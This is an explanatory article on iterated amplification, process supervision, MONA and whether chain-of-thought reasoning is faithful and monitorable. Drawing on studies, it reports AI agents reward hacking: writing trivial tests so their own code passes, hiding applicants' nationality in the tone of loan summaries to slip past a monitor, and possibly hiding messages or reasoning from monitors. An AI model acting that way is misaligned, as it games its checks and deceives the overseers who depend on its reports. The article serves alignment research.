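# Iterated amplification and distillation as a route to safety guarantees for black-box machine learning systems

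## Black-box models and the proposal in outline

Iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training machine learning systems on tasks that no person can perform or judge directly. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, set it out in 2016 and developed it over the next few years at OpenAI. In his scheme, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a weak AI model. A new model then learns to give the same answers quickly and without the person, and replaces the old model as the helper. Each round should yield a stronger model than the last. Christiano's aim is safety, and he hopes that if the first helper is "benign", meaning that it isn't trying to do anything its user would object to, its successors will be benign too, even though nobody can tell what goes on inside them.

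### Learned models and how people train them

The models are neural networks, each of which is a long list of numbers with a fixed recipe for using them to turn an input into an output. The numbers start out random. A training program runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the gap. After millions of adjustments the network may translate French very well, but its builders still can't identify where it stores a rule of grammar. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that builders usually know a large network predicts well in some domain but can't tell what it has learned about that domain. Mostly they change part of the input and see whether the output changes. A system that people can study only from the outside in this way is called a black box.

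The training signal is the measure that guides adjustments to the network. A person can label each example with the right answer, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat, and the network learns to predict the labels. A person can also demonstrate the task, for example by steering a robot by remote control, and the network learns to do the same. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score can come from a program, as in a video game, or from people. In one method that Christiano has worked on, a person says which of two attempts is better, a second network learns to predict those judgments, and the first network is trained using the predictions as its score.

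A test measures a trained network's average performance on inputs like those in the test. Christiano pointed out two gaps in this measure: real inputs may differ from the training inputs, and an average can hide rare events. His example is a system that behaves well except that once in a quadrillion decisions it tries to kill everyone. A test of a billion cases has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of catching it. He prefers to treat the two gaps as one problem, since in both the system encounters inputs that were absent or nearly absent from its training. The problem hardly matters for a spam filter, because someone notices the mistake, adds it to the data and retrains the filter, but it matters a great deal when a single decision can do irreversible damage.

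### Tasks that nobody can judge

All of the above takes for granted that a training signal exists. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where the signal could come from, and gave an example for each combination:

| | A program can judge | A person can judge | Neither can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from correct answers | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
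| Learning from rewards | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

They call the tasks in the last column "beyond human scale" and add economic policy, frontier science and the security of a large computer network as further examples. No single person can understand enough of the situation to judge whether the AI did well. Waiting would eventually show how well a transit system works, but each data point would take about ten years.

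So developers use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may track each other well enough while nobody is optimising for either. But once reinforcement learning maximises user ratings, it will favour anything that raises them, including keeping up fraudulent appearances and manipulating users into giving high scores. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-authored, had already made the wrong objective function one of its main categories of accident.

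Judging an AI by its results doesn't remove the difficulty. One example Christiano gave Filan is an AI that writes Christiano's emails. He can judge an email by reading it, but a system that has sent a hundred billion emails may be far better than he is at predicting what gets a reply. It is easier to judge the email after his friend has answered, and he can even wait three years and judge how the AI has affected the friendship. Waiting longer means he needs to know less in advance, but it also gives the AI more opportunity to influence the impressions he is judging by.

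### Copying people or chasing results

Ajeya Cotra describes the choice among existing training methods as a trade-off between narrow and broad training. In narrow training, the system copies an expert or is scored on how reasonable a person finds each step. This keeps it close to what people already do, which makes nasty surprises less likely but doesn't rule them out. It also means the system won't get much better at the task than people are. In broad training, the system acts for a long stretch, a person occasionally reports how satisfied they are with the consequences, and training favours the behaviour that led to higher satisfaction. This can produce strategies no human has thought of, but some of them will only raise the reported satisfaction.

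The line between the two ends is blurry. Suppose a person scores each step by how much it improved the situation, V(after) − V(before), where V is their intuitive sense of how good the situation is. Over a long task the middle terms cancel, so the scores add up to V(end) − V(start). A system that maximises this sum is maximising the person's impression of the final state, which step-by-step scoring was supposed to avoid. Step-by-step scoring therefore stays narrow only over short horizons.

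If the only systems people can make safe are those that copy human behaviour, they still need a way to get a system that is better than they are. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) proposes looking for a procedure that turns any given system into a better one, instead of trying to define good behaviour outright. Christiano imagines a weak question-answering system that doesn't know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with twenty seconds asks it how solubility is measured, then how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Together, the person and the system have answered a question that the system could not answer alone, without anyone having to write down a formula for a good answer.

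### The loop

Cotra puts the whole method into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
def IDA(H):
    A <- random initialization
    repeat:
        A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

H is the human and A is the current model. In Amplify(H, A), H works with the help of many calls to A. This combination is slow and expensive, but the hope is that it is more capable than A. Distill uses only narrow training methods to train a fast model to reproduce what the combination does. This fast model becomes the new A.

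Her worked example is a personal assistant. H begins by training A[0] to write emails and arrange meetings just as H would, which assumes much better imitation than anyone had when she wrote. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it runs faster, and H can start as many copies as the job needs. H has one copy find a slot for the client's recurring team meetings, another choose lunch and another balance the client's budget, then combines the results. The resulting decisions are better than H would make alone. A[1] is then trained to imitate this combined system instead of H alone, producing its decisions directly with a fraction of the resources. H then works with copies of A[1] to train A[2], and so on.

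The pseudocode starts with a model whose parameters are random, while the example starts with a competent imitator, but the difference is small. Christiano and colleagues note that a random model gives H no useful help, so in the early stages the model is in effect learning from H alone.

In theory, the model's capability grows quickly. Suppose H consults two copies of the current model per question, A[0] is useless and distillation is perfect. Then A[1] does the work of one person, A[2] of three, A[3] of seven and A[n] of 2ⁿ − 1. After twenty rounds, the model does the work of just over a million people.

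Perfect distillation is a big assumption, and the proposal also makes assumptions about the human. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) names two, that a person can break a piece of the task into clear smaller pieces and can do the smallest pieces. In its example, "defend a collection of servers and routers" splits into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact. After many more splits, a person only has to judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The 2018 experiments didn't test either ability, because they used toy algorithmic puzzles with a hand-written program in the human's place.

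### The AlphaGo Zero analogy

A year after Christiano's first post on amplification, Google DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, pointed out that it already worked by a loop of this kind. AlphaGo Zero learns two functions of the board position: p, which predicts the move the program will end up choosing, and v, which predicts who will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses p and v to decide which to explore further. This search is the amplification step, because it finds better moves than p does alone. In the distillation step, p is trained to predict the search's choice directly. A better p improves the next search, and the process converges when searching no longer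 improves on p.

The main difference is that a game of Go produces a winner even if both sides play at random, and that result keeps p and v tied to the actual game. Iterated amplification has no such result. How H splits questions and combines the replies implicitly determines what counts as a good answer. If H combines them badly, the next model learns to answer badly, and there is no final result to correct it. In the comments on the post, Christiano accepted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and gave this as part of the motivation for the later experiments.

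Christiano didn't want to use tree search itself. Tree search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would optimise that goal hard, even where it diverged from what people wanted. He hoped that letting a well-meaning system "think longer" might make it both smarter and better aligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. In an exchange on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said that people understand Monte Carlo tree search, but that a system made of aligned parts is not always aligned, and he didn't know what narrower assumption Christiano wanted to rely on.

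### From 2016 to 2026

Christiano published *Capability amplification* in October 2016. In March 2017 he described how amplification could be combined with safe training methods. He put the chance that this strategy would eventually produce benign, state-of-the-art reinforcement learners at "perhaps as high as 50%". The AlphaGo Zero post followed in October 2017. The paper with Shlegeris and Amodei came out in October 2018, and OpenAI announced it as an idea "in its very early stages".

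Researchers now classify iterated amplification and distillation as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) groups it with debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory running such oversight protocols in production. Undocumented use is possible, since companies don't publish everything about how they train their models, but the public evidence comes from experiments.

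### What "guarantee" can mean

A safety guarantee can mean a mathematical proof, and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) takes this approach. It treats a black-box model as an oracle, a device that returns answers, and assumes nothing about how it works. It seeks protocols whose guarantees hold for any oracle. This suits the subject because nobody knows what future models will be able to do. A proof still depends on assumptions. The paper criticizes debate, for example, for assuming that one of the two models argues for the truth, when the worry is that neither may be trustworthy.

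Christiano's posts offer no such proof for iterated amplification. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* gives a reason when discussing ALBA, his earlier version. A proof would need a mathematical model of humans as reasoners with limited computing power, in which a tree of people consulting further people does good work. No such model existed at the time of writing.

A bound on the probability of failure is a weaker requirement. In the protocol of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts an AI's answer only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If each check lets a false claim through at most one time in ten, and the checks err independently, three checks will all miss it at most one time in a thousand. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) relies on conformal methods, statistical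 techniques that typically use past cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. These bounds are useful for everyday errors, but they help much less with the one-in-a-quadrillion decision, which no realistic sample of past cases would contain. Multiplying the probabilities is also invalid if the checks tend to miss the same errors.

The safety argument for iterated amplification is that if the human at the start is benign, and each amplification and distillation step keeps the system benign, then every model in the series is benign. These premises are claims about people and neural networks, and any of them could be false.

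The method is also meant to prevent only intentional catastrophes, which is a narrower goal than making the system safe. Christiano made this clear in a comment on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, which had described the goal as an AI that, among other things, makes no catastrophic mistakes. An AI that tries to paint a wall and knocks the house down through incompetence could still meet his standard, but one that paints the wall perfectly and deliberately plants a bomb could not.

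## The case for reasoning in explicit steps

People can read what a large neural network writes, even though they can't read what happens inside it. A developer can therefore build an agent from many small steps, each done by a black-box model that outputs its result in a form a person can inspect. The agent's behaviour comes from how the steps are combined. The usual alternative is to train one model end to end to produce good outcomes.

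*Supervise process, not outcomes* (Ought, 2022) places supervising outcomes and supervising process at opposite ends of a spectrum. Supervising outcomes means adjusting every part of a system so that the final result scores better. Supervising process means judging whether each part makes sense as part of the work, without waiting for the result. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

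A system made of separate components is not necessarily process-based. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, consists of three networks, one of which looks like a model of the game. But training optimises all three jointly for reward, so that network only has to be useful to the other two and need not represent the game in any way a person could follow.

### Choosing a supplier

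Suppose a furniture maker asks an agent to choose next year's supplier of hinges. The agent looks for candidates, negotiates terms, compares the offers and recommends one. The hinges will bring in £150,000 of revenue whoever supplies them. Supplier A charges £100,000 and requires payment on delivery. Supplier B charges £120,000 but will send its bill after the end of the year if the agent asks. The firm trains the agent to maximise profit, which it measures as the cash left over in December.

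| Choice | Real cost | Paid by December | Measured profit | Real profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100,000 | £100,000 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| B, normal billing | £120,000 | £120,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| B, late billing | £120,000 | £0 | £150,000 | £30,000 |

Training on measured profit rewards the agent for asking B to bill late and then choosing B, which leaves the firm £20,000 worse off than choosing A. Neither step increases the reward on its own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*. They define it as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that are each necessary for that reward but not sufficient alone. The agent can learn this strategy without understanding accounting fraud, because training strengthens whatever actions came before high scores.

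The firm can patch the measure by counting unpaid bills, but only after somebody notices the trick. Farquhar and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent trained to make money through a computer discovers ransomware. A scanner on outgoing code would probably catch it. But if the developers then include the scanner's results in the training reward, a capable agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it.

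Now suppose the purchasing manager scores each step when the agent proposes it, according to how useful it looks, and the agent is trained to maximise only the current step's score. Asking B for late billing may still score well, since paying late is convenient. Recommending B over a cheaper rival scores badly, regardless of what the accounts will show in December. The agent also gains nothing during the negotiation by setting up a later choice of B.

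This scheme rewards a different bad strategy, writing a persuasive memo. If the manager favors a famous brand, C, the agent learns to recommend C and mention its history of late deliveries only in a footnote. The manager may also reject an unknown firm that would have been the best choice because she can't see why it is better.

Restricting the training objective to the current step matters as much as basing it on approval. If training maximised the sum of the manager's scores over the whole task, the agent could raise its total by taking early steps that made later ones easier to approve. For example, while looking for candidates, it might propose selection criteria that only C meets. The manager would find the criteria reasonable and would then see no alternative to C.

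### Four benefits that can come apart

Supporters of explicit steps expect four benefits from them, and a system can have some without the others.

People can check each step. Someone who can't judge a choice of supplier can still see whether a price in the comparison matches the quote. Ought's example is a search for evidence on iron supplements. For each study, the system checks whether it addresses the question, whether it was a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether the risk of bias is acceptably low. It throws out the studies that fail and summarises the rest. A person can demonstrate or correct any of these small tasks straight away. This assumes that the written steps are the reasoning that actually produced the answer.

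Training need not reward any step for its distant consequences, but this benefit comes from the training signal, not from readable text. A model that wrote out every thought in plain English could still learn the late-billing trick if the firm trained it on December's cash. A developer could also train a model on immediate approval even if its intermediate work were unreadable. That would remove the reward for setting up later tricks, but the overseer would have much less to check.

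Explicit steps let a developer locate a fault. If the firm chooses a terrible supplier, the manager may find that the comparison step treated a price per hundred hinges as a price per hinge. She can repair that step without changing the others. With a single end-to-end network, she could add the case to the training data, but she couldn't be sure that this would fix the fault. The advantage lasts only as long as each component keeps its original function. Ought warned that once developers tune all the components to improve one global metric, nobody can interpret a component in isolation.

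Finally, explicit steps make at least part of a system's aims readable. A single network's aims are somewhere in its weights, but an agent made of steps follows written instructions about which question to ask next and what to do with the answer. An inspector can search these instructions for a step that works out how to keep the manager from noticing something. This is probably the weakest of the four benefits, because a capable component could work that out internally. Written procedures also don't make goals easy to change. Corporations, for example, have many written procedures, and their goals are still hard to change.

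### Five versions of the idea

Christiano's version, from 2014, is the approval-directed agent. It estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating, whereas a goal-directed agent chooses actions for their expected results. In chess it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage than they would in a goal-directed agent. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly too, but it doesn't pursue a distorted goal against her wishes. He also wanted approval to govern the agent's internal decisions, such as which calculation to run next, down to the level where a program just executes its next instruction.

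An overseer can't rate every action. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a protocol that needs only a few ratings. One learner proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. In the remaining 1% of cases, a second learner decides whether to challenge the proposal, and if it does, a human operator scores it. The learners choose as if their choices will be scored. The operator can also use other approval-directed agents to help with the scoring, which is already close to amplification.

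To design the process, Ought wants to break a long task into short ones that are meaningful on their own, and to train a model for each short task on human demonstrations or feedback. Splitting up a task can itself be one of the short tasks, so the designer doesn't have to foresee every split. A process-based business adviser would imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools for examining them, while an outcome-based one would learn from business returns.

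Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, divides the work by role in his "open agency" model. Generative models take a goal as a prompt and propose many plans, most of which are discarded. A varied set of critics helps people choose among the plans, and separate task-oriented agents carry out the chosen one in increments, with budgets and deadlines. Monitoring then guides revisions. Drexler finds single agents unproblematic for narrow jobs such as driving, and intends his scheme for jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. He says that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the roles.

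*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, proposes limiting AI systems to abilities within the human range. The systems would be good at chess, for example, for the same reasons people are. Familiar laws and institutions could then cope with them, since those were made for people. Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why, and wants to use as little of it as possible and record where all of it is. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, also from Conjecture, recommends building AI "by component" and using language models sparingly. The 2023 proposal gives few technical details, which Conjecture withheld because it believed other developers were racing towards more powerful systems.

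The philosopher Joe Carlsmith borrows Drexler's term to describe any attempt to build a more transparent agent out of parts that remain black boxes. He compares such an agent to a corporation. Nobody can read the employees' brains, but if their memos faithfully record what drives the firm's decisions, an outsider can understand the firm much better than any single brain. Carlsmith regards the written reasoning of current language models as the most prominent example of this approach. He thinks one could be fairly confident that no employee was plotting if the whole corporation consisted of copies of GPT-4 writing readable text, because GPT-4's abilities are limited. With much more capable parts, that confidence would need another basis.

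### Process supervision on school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters that wrote its solutions line by line. For outcome supervision, they trained on the model's own solutions that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained on solutions written by people, or on human judgments of where a solution first went wrong.

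They also trained two kinds of reward model, networks that score solutions. One kind learned to predict whether the final answer would be correct, and the other whether the steps so far were correct. At test time the language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong on 1,319 test problems. For each of ten systems, people then checked 200 solutions with correct final answers for mistakes in the steps.

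| Training of the language model | How one solution was picked | Wrong answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
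| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning from a step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome supervision produced almost as many correct answers, but more of them rested on faulty reasoning. Someone who looked only at the answers would have missed most of the difference. The figures in the last column are noisy. The 3.8% falls to 0.5% if both raters have to find the mistake and rises to 7.1% if one is enough.

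The fifth row complicates the case for process supervision. That system was not trained on human judgments of steps and had only five worked examples in its prompt, yet it made few hidden mistakes. Uesato and colleagues found that reward models trained only on final answers agreed more closely with human labels for steps than with the final-answer labels they had learned from. Perhaps a network can recognise correct arithmetic more easily than an error that happens to lead to the right answer. The researchers cautioned that the effect might be specific to this dataset.

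*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) studied step-level supervision further, using school mathematics. These problems have known answers, and no line of a solution can change how someone marks the next one. Experiments on them can therefore test whether checking steps improves the reasoning, but not what happens when an early step influences a later evaluation.

### MONA

The 2025 DeepMind paper is about that second situation. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training optimizes each step only for its immediate reward, while the overseer who scores the step considers its later effects. In the formulas below, *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, *r* is a reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

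```
Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses a(i) to maximise
    r(s(i), a(i)) + expected [ γ·r(s(i+1), a(i+1)) + γ²·r(s(i+2), a(i+2)) + ... ]

MONA chooses a(i) to maximise
    r_immediate(s(i), a(i)) + r_approval(s(i), a(i))
```

The approval term is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It resembles the V(after) − V(before) score, whose middle terms cancel when the scores are summed over a long task. The cancellation doesn't occur in MONA because training never adds up the scores of different steps.

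Farquhar and colleagues prove a small theorem about the resulting incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. When a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to control the current situation, reward and approval, but not any later situation or reward. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent therefore still has a reason to fool the overseer about the current step, but no reason to influence conditions for a later one.

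They trained agents both ways on three tasks, with the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program. Another model scored whether the tests were correct but ignored whether they covered the problem, and the program's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. Ordinary training produced correct but very easy tests, for example tests that all had the same answer, followed by programs that passed them and did badly on proper tests. The MONA agent earned a lower training score and wrote better programs. (The researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer", since otherwise it would have had little left to learn.)

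The second task was a loan application. The agent rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the synthetic data, the correct decision matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and matched nationality every time. Under ordinary training, the agent scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, it praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with identical figures, it stressed how little she had left over. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance collapsed, while the MONA agent's didn't change.

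The monitor may not have taught the agent to hide mentions of nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded these mentions, and the agent still hid them. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third task was a simple grid world with two blocks, a hole and a camera. An agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move, and the episode ended when the camera saw a block go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera and scored twice. The one-step agent pushed in a single block, as intended. With a lot of noise added to the approval signal, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well, but it still performed strongly without cheating over a range of horizons.

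Each task contained a hack by design, and the language-model tasks were only two steps long. The experiments therefore support the mechanism, but they can't show how much such short-sighted training would hurt performance on long, real tasks.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with an apparently better one. A frozen copy of a model made the loan decision from the summary, and they used the result as the approval score. The hack came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks like a good idea, not on what happens after it. Farquhar and colleagues see a similar danger if the overseer delegates the forecast to a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without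 telling anyone how the agent would get it. The overseer in iterated amplification constantly relies on AI helpers, so it matters a great deal whether they explain a step or only predict its score.

### What explicit steps cost

Outcome training may work better. Ought conceded that training a system end to end would almost always improve it on any single metric, and that vision and language research had already moved to end-to-end training. Conjecture calls its own path slower and compares it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that took a lot of bespoke human work and was far weaker than the self-taught AlphaZero. Systems trained with MONA get less measured reward than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, almost by definition. Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, baffled expert onlookers, and it would have been hard or impossible to learn from the approval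 of people who thought it was a blunder.

One reply is that the metric and the goal can differ. In the programming task, the agent with the lower score wrote the better programs. Another reply is that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it, so an agent that learns from approval can become better than its overseer at the task. Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA can reach superhuman performance this way. Carlsmith expects explicit steps to carry a significant "tax" in the long run, but thinks it may sometimes be worth accepting. Work that people could trust from an advanced AI would help with other safety problems, even if it were occasional and very expensive.

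A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ought's post made the subtler objection that human supervision is scarce and might do more good if spent on specifying the outcome better. That seems right for Go or for programs with thorough tests, but for a transit system or a thirty-year forecast there may be no outcome to specify in time. The performance objection is therefore strongest where people can measure success quickly and correctly, which are also the tasks that need iterated amplification least. Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

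### Good steps, bad plans

A series of sensible steps can still add up to a bad plan. Suppose the furniture maker's agent picks the cheapest reliable supplier for hinges, then for screws, then for glue, and the manager rightly approves each choice. After three years, all the supplies come through one port, which then closes. MONA would not have prevented this. It would only have ensured that training never favoured the dependence for its own sake, so the bad result is an accident. Accidents are preferable to a strategy that training has selected because it gets past the overseer, but they can still do serious damage.

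The obvious remedy is to examine the plan as a whole. In Drexler's model, critics compare complete plans before anyone acts, and people revise them as results come in. In MONA, the overseer can lower her approval of a step because of where it is leading. Both approaches require someone who can tell where the plan is leading. Shorter steps are easier to judge, but more of the plan then depends on how the steps connect. Making the steps longer gives the agent more room to cheat within a single step, which MONA doesn't address. In the programming task, for example, the agent could have written a program that recognised the expected tests and returned stored answers.

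The objection is more serious if the model has aims that this training didn't give it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive but guarantees nothing about the model's behaviour. A model that acquired a lasting character elsewhere might pursue a plan over many steps, each of which deserved approval. Carlsmith worries that opaque components might coordinate, for instance through messages hidden in their written reasoning or in a shared memory. He suggests paraphrasing the text passed between components to remove hidden signals, and testing whether editing the agent's reasoning changes its behaviour.

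## Do written steps show the real reasoning?

Checking an agent's written steps is useful only if they were connected to its decision. In current language models, these steps are usually a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A model can produce one simply by being asked to think step by step. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to write at length before answering, with a reward that depends on the final answer. Written reasoning is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer.

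A model's written steps may be a justification for an answer it reached some other way. Suppose a model recommends brand C to the furniture maker because the purchasing manager likes it, but writes a paragraph about C's delivery times. Every sentence in that paragraph may be true, so checking them all wouldn't reveal why the model chose C.

Alternatively, the words may help produce the answer but carry a meaning that readers don't share. After a lot of training on results, the phrase "standard terms" might come to signal to the model's later steps that nobody will check this supplier's invoices, while the manager would take it for a remark about payment.

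### Planting a hint

Researchers test for invented justifications by adding something to the question that should not affect the answer, then checking whether it changes the answers and whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) added a remark to each multiple-choice question in which the user leans towards a wrong option. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the remark, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answers.

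The test can only measure a hint's average effect across many answers, because a model might have given any particular wrong answer without the hint. It also covers only planted influences, so written steps that mention every planted hint could still omit a bias that nobody tested. The steps could also mention a hint but misstate how much it affected the answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Such models produce two texts, the thinking and the answer that the user normally reads. In 10,506 cases a misleading hint influenced the answer. The models acknowledged the hint only in the thinking in 55.4% of these cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone reading both texts would therefore have seen the hint acknowledged in about 88% of cases, and someone reading only the answers in about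 a third. The figures differed a lot between models and between kinds of hint.

This matters for any system built from many calls to a model, because a call may pass on only its answer. An overseer who wants to trace these influences also has to save each call's thinking, and will still miss some influences.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, cite Anthropic's "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" (2025) as some of the evidence that written reasoning is an incomplete record. They still think it is worth reading, since a monitor can catch much misbehaviour without a complete record.

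### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Researchers can also cut the written reasoning short, or insert a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there, and then ask for the answer again. If the answer changes, the text was helping to produce it, but if it almost never changes, the model probably isn't using the text to reach its answer.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the written steps were made up. On an easy question, the model may be able to answer without them, as a person can recall that seven eights are fifty-six before explaining why. A model that corrects the planted mistake will also look unfaithful, although it is reasoning well. A changed answer shows only that the text matters, not that the model uses the words as readers do, since garbling a coded message would also change what its recipient does.

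*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a method that needs fewer resources. A language model grades the written steps for legibility, meaning whether a person could follow them, and for coverage, meaning whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The grades make it easy to notice when a new model starts writing gibberish or skipping steps. But a complete and well-written justification would still get high grades even if the model never used it.

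### Answering subquestions separately

Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked whether splitting a question into subquestions makes the reasoning more faithful, as well as adding capability. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections, to one model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

With ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons in free prose and then picks an option. In "chain-of-thought decomposition", it writes subquestions and answers them one after another in a single text, with the original question in context throughout. In "factored decomposition", it also writes subquestions, but a new call answers each one with nothing else in its context. For example, one call receives only the question of when The Shins formed (1996), and another only the question of when Paramore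 formed (2004). Later subquestions can include earlier answers. A final call gets the original question and all the subquestions and answers, then picks an option.

The call that supplies the date for The Shins receives no information about what the user believes or what the date is for, so it can't adjust the date to please the user.

| | No written reasoning | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
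|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher = relies on more of it) | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The middle two methods help distinguish the effect of writing subquestions from the effect of answering them in separate contexts. In the test with planted mistakes, most of the improvement came from writing subquestions at all, probably because the final answer then clearly depends on the subanswers. When the user suggested an answer, writing subquestions in one context made the model easier to sway, and only separate contexts helped. Ordinary written reasoning also left the model easier to sway than no reasoning, which is a reason to doubt that a written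 argument shows independent thought.

Using separate contexts didn't remove the suggestion's influence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that the model can still ignore subanswers that don't fit its bias when it makes the final call. In a second test, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right option was always A. The two methods that used one context lost 1.2 and 2.8 points of accuracy, while the method with separate contexts gained 2.1, which the researchers attributed to noise. This test gives no reason to prefer separate contexts.

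Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary chain of thought. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense on its own, got no useful answer, and repeated the question. The researchers only prompted the model and didn't train it to decompose questions, so training might reduce the loss. They also tested a single model, older than today's reasoning models, and had no independent way of knowing what its real reasoning was. The result is good evidence that separation blocks one kind of influence, but it only weakly indicates how much separation would help with today's models.

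### What a model can do silently

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network passes information up through a stack of layers. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes a token and reads it back as input. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can handle therefore has to go through the text, which serves as working memory.

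Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring a model's written reasoning on the grounds that the model has to write to succeed at hard enough tasks. On easier tasks, it may still write its reasoning down from a habit picked up in training. While this habit lasts, it is useful to monitors. For example, models about to exploit a flaw in their training have written "Let's hack", which a monitor can search for. But if a model could have done the whole task silently, innocent text is very weak evidence that its reasoning was innocent.

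On tasks that require writing, innocent text is better evidence but still not proof, because the model may write down the harmless part of its work and do the incriminating part silently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), compares this to a revolutionary who knows the secret police will read his notebook, so he can't write down the plot but can still write down train times. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

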